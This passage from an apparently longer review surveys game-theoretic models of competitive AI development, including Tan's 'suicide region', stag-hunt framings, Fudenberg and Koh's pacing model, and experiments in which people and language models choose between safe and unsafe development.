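A second effect appears once teams know their own capabilities, because weaker teams choose lower safety levels. With enmity and μ both 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.40 and a rival with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.40 if only the winner's safety level counts, but 0.325 if both teams' levels count equally. Averaged over all possible pairs, counting both levels raises the risk of disaster from 67 to 75 percent, even if the teams don't change their choices. But the teams respond to equal weighting by reducing their safety levels from a half to a third of their capability, which raises the risk to 83 percent.

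Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger role for the loser makes the race more dangerous regardless of what the teams know. That seems right for hostile teams but not for friendly ones. With private information, no luck, enmity of 0.2 and μ = 1, the risk is 44 percent if only the winner's safety counts. If w is 0.75 or less, both teams keep full safety and the risk is zero. This calculation is not in their article, though they note that weak teams become more careful when enmity is low.

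The reason goes back to the section on enmity, where even friendly teams ran a large risk because the weakest team rarely won, so it had little to lose by cutting safety and did so first. When the loser's safety counts, a weak team that cuts safety also endangers a rival's success, which it values at 0.8. It therefore stays careful, and the stronger teams lose their reason to cut safety.

### Does a worse disaster restrain anyone?

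In the original model, teams take more care when they would lose more from a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the same for their version. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, concludes instead that the size of the loss has no effect on the decision to go first if everyone bears the loss equally.

Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise each player loses D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

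deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − p)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever pV is greater than I. The table shows this for V = 100, I = 10 and an 80 percent chance of safety.

| Cost of disaster, D | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of going first | Nobody deploys |
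|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | −40 | 70 | 0 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a player prefers deploying to letting the rival go first, even though deploying has a negative expected value. Tan calls this range of values the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a worse disaster lowers the expected value of deploying without making it less attractive than coming second. The trap resembles the one that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in crowded industries.

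Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. Refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a developer in this way, since the rival's AGI could be as dangerous to it as its own.

#### Why the original model gives a different answer

The same cancellation partly occurs in the original model. If two teams are equally careful, the value of taking a win from the rival is s times the difference between winning and losing, however bad a disaster would be. But in that model a team takes the win by cutting its own safety, which creates new danger. Suppose a disaster is 100 points worse than winning. A safety cut of 0.01 then lowers the team's expected payoff by one point in races it would have won anyway. If a disaster is 1,000 points worse, the same cut lowers it by ten points.

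In Tan's model, the danger is the same whichever player deploys, because the chance of safety rises with time spent on research, and at any given moment both players have spent the same time. If holding back did make the AGI safer, the size of the disaster, D, would matter again. Suppose that when one player holds back, the rival takes longer and deploys an AGI with an 85 percent chance of safety instead of 80 percent. Going first is then still better by 45 points if D is 500, but worse by 180 points if D is 5,000.

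The result also depends on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. The last column of the table shows the payoff if both wait. At D = 500, a player that knew its rival would wait would also prefer to wait, since waiting gives it 0 and deploying gives it −30. If it knew the rival would deploy, it would prefer to try to deploy first. In a simple version of the game where each player chooses once, both waiting and both deploying are therefore stable outcomes. At D = 200, a player would deploy even if it knew that the rival would wait. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region but also makes it possible for both players to wait.

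Tan acknowledges a related disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, whose model finds that restraint is stable if the shared loss is large enough. Tan explains that their model describes countries deciding whether to begin a race, while the suicide region describes a race already under way. The distinction is reasonable, but a race under way can also stop if each side can verify that the other has stopped. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rival is still far from being able to deploy. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

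#### When each player trusts itself more

A worse disaster can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first then includes an extra term,

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety),

which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a player rates its own AGI at 80 percent and the rival's at 70, the advantage in the example rises from 70 to 120 points at D = 500, and to 570 at D = 5,000. Both players can hold this belief at once, although they can't both be right. At D = 500, such a player would deploy first even if the AGI were worthless, because it would expect to lose 110 by deploying and 150 by leaving the job to its rival.

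For this reason Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race by itself. It would raise everyone's estimate of D but leave the prize unchanged. The two proposed remedies change the payoffs. One is to make a developer deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. For a player to wait as long as is best for both players combined, the liability would have to be 2D, because each player loses D in a disaster. Tan concedes that no company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D = 500, the second player would need about 48 percent of it.

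### When firms can keep adjusting their speed

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster hits both firms alike, but in their model, where firms can change speed at any moment, greater danger does restrain them. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's AI has moved beyond the safety threshold. If the leader pauses, the danger stops growing, at least until its rival catches up, so waiting has a benefit that it lacks in the suicide region.

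The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike once AI is ahead of safety:

- If the hazard is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting slowdown together.
- If it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves, which means keeping AI in step with safety.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

To see where the boundaries come from, suppose that safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed, and that each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate 2 and lowers its rival's at rate 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, so its profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard is constant and below 0.5, racing is worth the danger for both firms. If a firm's rival will race anyway, slowing down reduces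 the firm's profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. The firm will therefore keep racing unless the hazard is above 1.

Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this range where the hazard grows with distance. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then also paces, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start.

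The threat of a race can sustain such an arrangement. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops pacing. The threat is less effective if firms can hide their progress.

Faster safety research favours restraint here, unlike in some of Stafford and colleagues' examples. If safety advances at 90 percent of top speed instead of 50 percent, the hazard boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm now gains very little by racing. A hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, now rules out racing as a fixed policy. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace.

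One limit of Fudenberg and Koh's model is that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. The firms therefore cannot get ahead by neglecting safety work, as teams can in the original model.

### Is it worth being first?

All these models assume that a lead is valuable, but some critics doubt that this is true for AI developers. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. Chess champions may play hard against one another, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Likewise, the fact that companies are hurrying to build AI does not show that hurrying serves their interests. Grace compares them to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do so, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

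The objection works against anyone who infers the payoffs from the behaviour. Even the original model does not imply that speed is always the best choice, since two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's keep full safety if μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. But the image of the horse leaves out the feature that largely explains the suicide region. Soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse would sack only the neighbour's city, whereas a disaster in these models destroys every city, including one that left its own horse outside. If the neighbours are certain to bring theirs in, refusing the horse offers little protection, and a selfish city may want its chance at the treasure.

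*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that rivals are certain to go ahead. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains. On that view, a racer creates part of the danger it hopes to escape.

#### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, assigns payoffs to the choice between building and pausing. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the builder loses control, both lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI affects the outcome.

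Building alone is worth pW − (1 − p)D, where p is again the chance of safety. This is more than 0, the payoff from a mutual pause, only if the chance of disaster is below

W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level, where each side builds no matter what the other does, and a stag hunt above it. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each hunter prefers the stag but goes for the rabbit if the other might leave. The switch comes at a 10 percent chance of disaster if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The suicide-region example at D = 500 is also a stag hunt.

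The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argued online that deterrence fails for AGI unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. He reasoned that building AGI and using it are the same act, unlike owning and firing nuclear weapons, so a country cannot retaliate against a rival that builds it in secret. The essay answers that a mutual pause in a stag hunt needs no retaliation, because neither side wants to break it. Ash's 50 percent figure is right only if D equals W.

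Secrecy remains a problem, however, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* accepts that verification is the hard part. The essay does not calculate how confident a side must be that its rival will also pause, but its payoffs imply that pausing is better only if the probability is above pW / [(1 − p)D]. If D is nine times W, that threshold is 63 percent at a 15 percent chance of disaster, 44 percent at 20 and 11 percent at 50. When the chance of disaster is just above the 10 percent switch point, a side would have to be almost certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay also quotes, made the strongest case for pessimism in 2024. He argued that if a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, each side will fear that the other is about to break out of any agreement.

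The sides may also disagree about the numbers. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma when D is nine times W, even if its rival puts the chance at 20 percent and would gladly pause. A commenter on the essay notes that a leader who expects AI to prevent death from old age may value winning much more highly, which raises the level at which the game changes.

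The essay's author adds in the comments that pausing could become the only equilibrium if a loser's AI can also cause the disaster. Suppose both teams finish their AIs and each AI fails independently. Building a second AI then adds a second danger, and pausing is the better choice even against a rival that builds once the chance of disaster exceeds W/D, or about 11 percent when D is nine times W. Giving weight to the loser's safety had the opposite effect for hostile teams in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, because those teams have to build something and may skimp on safety that mainly benefits a rival. In the essay's model, a team can remove its share of the danger completely by staying out.

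#### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the value of the prize in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published by the legal and security site Lawfare. They argue that AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line, and that a lead is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods private. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

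In race-model terms, leaks raise the value of second place. In Abraham and colleagues' example, first place is worth 10 and second place 4, so a country gains by accelerating alone. The country would not gain if copying raised the value of second place above 5.

The lack of a finish line is a weaker objection to the case for racing, because even a temporary lead gives firms a reason to hurry if it earns them money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also has no finish line, firms earn profits continuously, each firm's profit depends on its own capability and its rival's, and the firms race forever when the hazard is low.

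A stronger reply is that AI which improves itself could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson consider this the best argument against their view. They answer that technologies usually show diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would limit the leader, and that competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Leaks partly support this answer, but they would have to help competitors keep up with a leader whose progress was accelerating. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, show that leads can last for decades when they rest on manufacturing skill and heavy investment. The more AI progress depends on large stocks of chips, the more it resembles those cases.

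They also warn that talk of a race can help create one, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat. In a stag hunt, such talk is harmful because it lowers each side's confidence that the other would pause.

### When competition delays deployment or pays for safety

Two economics papers from 2026 show that competition need not make firms hasty or careless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy an AI product now or test it and decide later. Deployment reveals to everyone whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for the harm for which the firm is liable. The first firm to deploy keeps more than half of the market if a rival joins later.

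Early deployment therefore gives a rival a reason to hurry, because it takes customers away, and a reason to wait, because it provides free information. The table gives one firm's expected payoff in two examples that use the paper's set-up but are not in the paper. In each, the firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the two periods count equally.

| | Uninformative tests, small first-mover advantage | Perfect tests, large first-mover advantage |
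|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0.35 |
| Deploy alone | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Both deploy | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In the first example, the product has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to deploy keeps 55 percent of the market. Each firm wants the other to find out whether the product is safe, so neither deploys, although both would earn more if both did. In the second, the product has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and the first firm to deploy keeps 80 percent. Each firm deploys early whatever the other does, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had waited for the test results.

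Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the timing of deployment depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. As that risk rises, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too late, judged by their joint profits. At the highest levels of risk, neither firm deploys in the first period, which maximises those profits. Delay that costs the firms money may still be good for society, since the firms pay for only part of the harm. But the incentive to wait depends on being able to learn from a rival's failure, so it would be much weaker for a disaster that nobody survives or can reverse.

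*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that buy access to a language model and compete for customers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation and raises its costs. An agency that pays for extra safety training has fewer accidents, so its costs fall and it can take business from its rivals. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses, as teams do in the original model, but here the result is that agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because safety helps a company compete instead of slowing it down.

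The company that supplies the model may still spend too little on safety, since its customers keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum would raise spending, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy analyzes only smaller errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

That limit matters because the travel agency bears the consequences of its own mistakes. *To regulate or not* similarly assumes that the risk falls only on AI developers who skip precautions. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* describes the same pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which hurry to fix untrustworthy behaviour when customers complain. Customers can punish a company only for failures they notice and survive, so this kind of competition protects much less against a hidden flaw whose first visible effect is a catastrophe.

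## Experiments with people and language models

Mathematical models assume that developers work out their best choice. Two experiments from 2026 test how players actually behave, one with people and one with language models. Both use a simpler game than the original model. In each round, every company chooses only between safe and unsafe development.

### The two-choice race

The game comes from *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues. A safe company advances one step per round and pays 1 for its precautions. An unsafe company advances 1.5 steps and pays nothing. In the version the experiments use, the two companies also share a market worth 4 in every round, in proportion to their speed. Two safe companies therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6.

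The company that gets furthest wins a large prize. But an unsafe company may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe.

In the original model, a team can reduce its safety level by any amount, but it chooses only once. Here a company can be unsafe in one round out of ten, which is much like a small reduction in safety, and it can also react to its rival's last move. All companies are equally capable, so the only way to get ahead is to be unsafe. The setback harms only the company that took the risk, whereas a disaster in the original model harms everyone.

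Han and colleagues study a population of companies that tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Suppose that the prize is so large that round earnings hardly matter, and that a company is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It also finishes in two thirds of the time, so each win is worth 1.5 times as much per round. Its total is 2.25 × (1 − risk), so unsafe development spreads unless the risk is above 78 percent.

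Yet two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 33 percent, because 0.5 is then more than 0.75 × (1 − risk). Between 33 and 78 percent, companies end up developing unsafely even though they would all earn more by being safe. With five companies, this "dilemma zone" extends to 94 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the companies themselves because the prize arrives sooner, a benefit that the original model leaves out.

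Han and colleagues also try a version in which a setback hurts the safe rival too. When the prize is large, neither boundary moves, because a setback can do almost no further harm to a company that has lost the race. In very long races, where earnings from the rounds outweigh the prize, safe strategies usually take over, and some extra risk-taking can raise total earnings.

### How often people chose unsafe development

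Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play this game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, and each person played a company in a technological race. After every round, each player saw the other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The experiment was completed by 340 people.

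A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who was unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The table compares people's choices with the equilibria that Domingos and Han calculate. Payoffs are in units for an average race of nine rounds, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

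| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 0% | 56% |

In the equilibrium analysis, each player chooses one of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or starting with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copying the rival's last move. "Always safe" is never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, one unsafe round carries a risk of less than 7 percent, and the rival can expect about 103 units instead of 59.

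At a maximum of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. Against a player who is always unsafe, a copier stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units with no risk, while matching the unsafe player from the start would bring only 7. Losing on purpose makes sense in this game because the loser cannot suffer a setback, whereas a disaster that harms everyone would also harm the loser.

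People responded to risk far less than the equilibria imply. Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would develop more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, but found no difference. At the 90 percent level, a winner who was unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. Participants who picked riskier options from six coin-toss gambles before the race were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

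The higher rate of unsafe choices at 10 percent risk is weaker evidence than it looks. Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk group. When they control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels cannot be distinguished from chance. At 10 percent risk, two players who both choose unsafe also earn slightly more than two who both choose safe, so unsafe choices at that level are not a failure to cooperate.

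### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the risk level did. Among players who had just chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. At those odds, someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would do so 65 percent of the time.

Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than a reaction to the rival. When Domingos and Han let each pair have its own baseline rate of unsafe play, the odds of unsafe play rose by only a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase still fits the idea behind most race models, that one developer's carelessness gives others a reason to be careless.

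The effect in the paper's title is less robust. If both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent probability to 57 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just been unsafe, those ahead were more likely than those behind to be unsafe again.

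Players get ahead only by being unsafe. A player who leads by a full step has been unsafe two more times than the rival, so people who like taking risks tend to be in front. That could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the theory that capable laggards gamble. Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses of position and rivals' moves in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

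### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. Five of the seven are small, fast versions rather than their makers' strongest models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56 percent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

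The next table shows how five of the models responded to risk over whole races. The first row is the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
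| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

No model in the table follows the evolutionary prediction. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at 10 percent and almost always safe at 90. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it was also safe at 60, so it made roughly the choices that give two identical players the highest joint payoff.

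A model's average can be close to people's even when it plays very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped players who made similar choices and found eleven common patterns of play. About 13 percent of players, including half of those played by GPT-5.4-nano, fitted none of them. People produced all eleven patterns, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's, but it barely predicted GPT-5.4-nano's, even though that model's average was the closest to people's.

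It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. In another test, retelling the same game with a different story changed the rate of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

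Instructions had an even larger effect. Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 points, depending on the model, when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. This sensitivity to the prompt is a problem for simulations that give each company a character. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), language models run AI companies and divide their effort among research, safety and products. Dividing effort is closer to setting a continuous safety level than to choosing between safe and unsafe, but the prompt also describes each model's company, for example as having a "safety-research thesis". Such a description could largely determine how much effort the company puts into safety.

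### Three, four and five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies, using only the two OpenAI models. They ran ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. The last two columns show what each company earns per round under their payoff rule.

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Earnings if all are safe | Earnings if all are unsafe |
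|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as companies joined. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding companies makes safety less rewarding as well as adding rivals. The market stays at 4 however many companies share it, while each safe company still pays 1 for precautions, so with five companies safe development loses money in every round. Under the same payoff rule, two companies that are always safe earn more than two that are always unsafe only if the maximum risk is above 13 percent. For five companies, the threshold is 33 percent.

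Han and colleagues' dilemma zone widens with the number of companies because a larger group is more likely to include one that always ignores safety. The experiment also removes this effect, since every company is a copy of the same language model and a larger group adds no new kind of competitor. It is therefore a weak test of any of the theories about the number of firms.

### What the experiments leave untested

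Neither study reports results for different levels of enmity or different ways of sharing the prize. In the experiment with people, a player who narrowly lost a nine-round race after mostly unsafe play kept about 17 units, while the winner had about 118 if there was no setback. This corresponds to an enmity of about 0.86 on the original model's scale, and enmity was similar at every risk level. Pham and colleagues describe prompts that present rivals either as partners in restraint or as enemies in a zero-sum contest, which is close to varying enmity, but they report no results for these prompts.

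An experiment could easily add a test of whether sharing the prize changes behaviour. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player facing a rival who is always unsafe expects 27 units from matching the rival and 17 from copying it half a step behind. If the loser received 11 of the 100 prize units, staying half a step behind would have a slightly higher expected payoff. In theory, therefore, even a small second prize could change behaviour.

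The experiments also provide little evidence about shared disasters, because a player loses nothing when a rival suffers a setback. Players therefore don't have to consider the danger their haste creates for others. In Gan's model, that danger is one of the two forces behind the race.

It is hard to know how far the human results apply to real developers. The participants were 28 years old on average, 44 percent were from South Africa, and the most they could lose from a setback was usually between £2 and £3. Someone who gambles that much for fun may be far more careful with a company. But a chief executive also faces pressure for results from investors and governments, which the participants did not. Real developers could therefore be either more or less reckless than the participants.

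Role-playing exercises include more of that pressure but give up experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and technology firms developing advanced AI. Races usually developed between the firms, and agreements to slow down were hard to reach and often involved deception. These are the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, not measured effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The two-choice race rules out that kind of deception because each player sees the other's last move.
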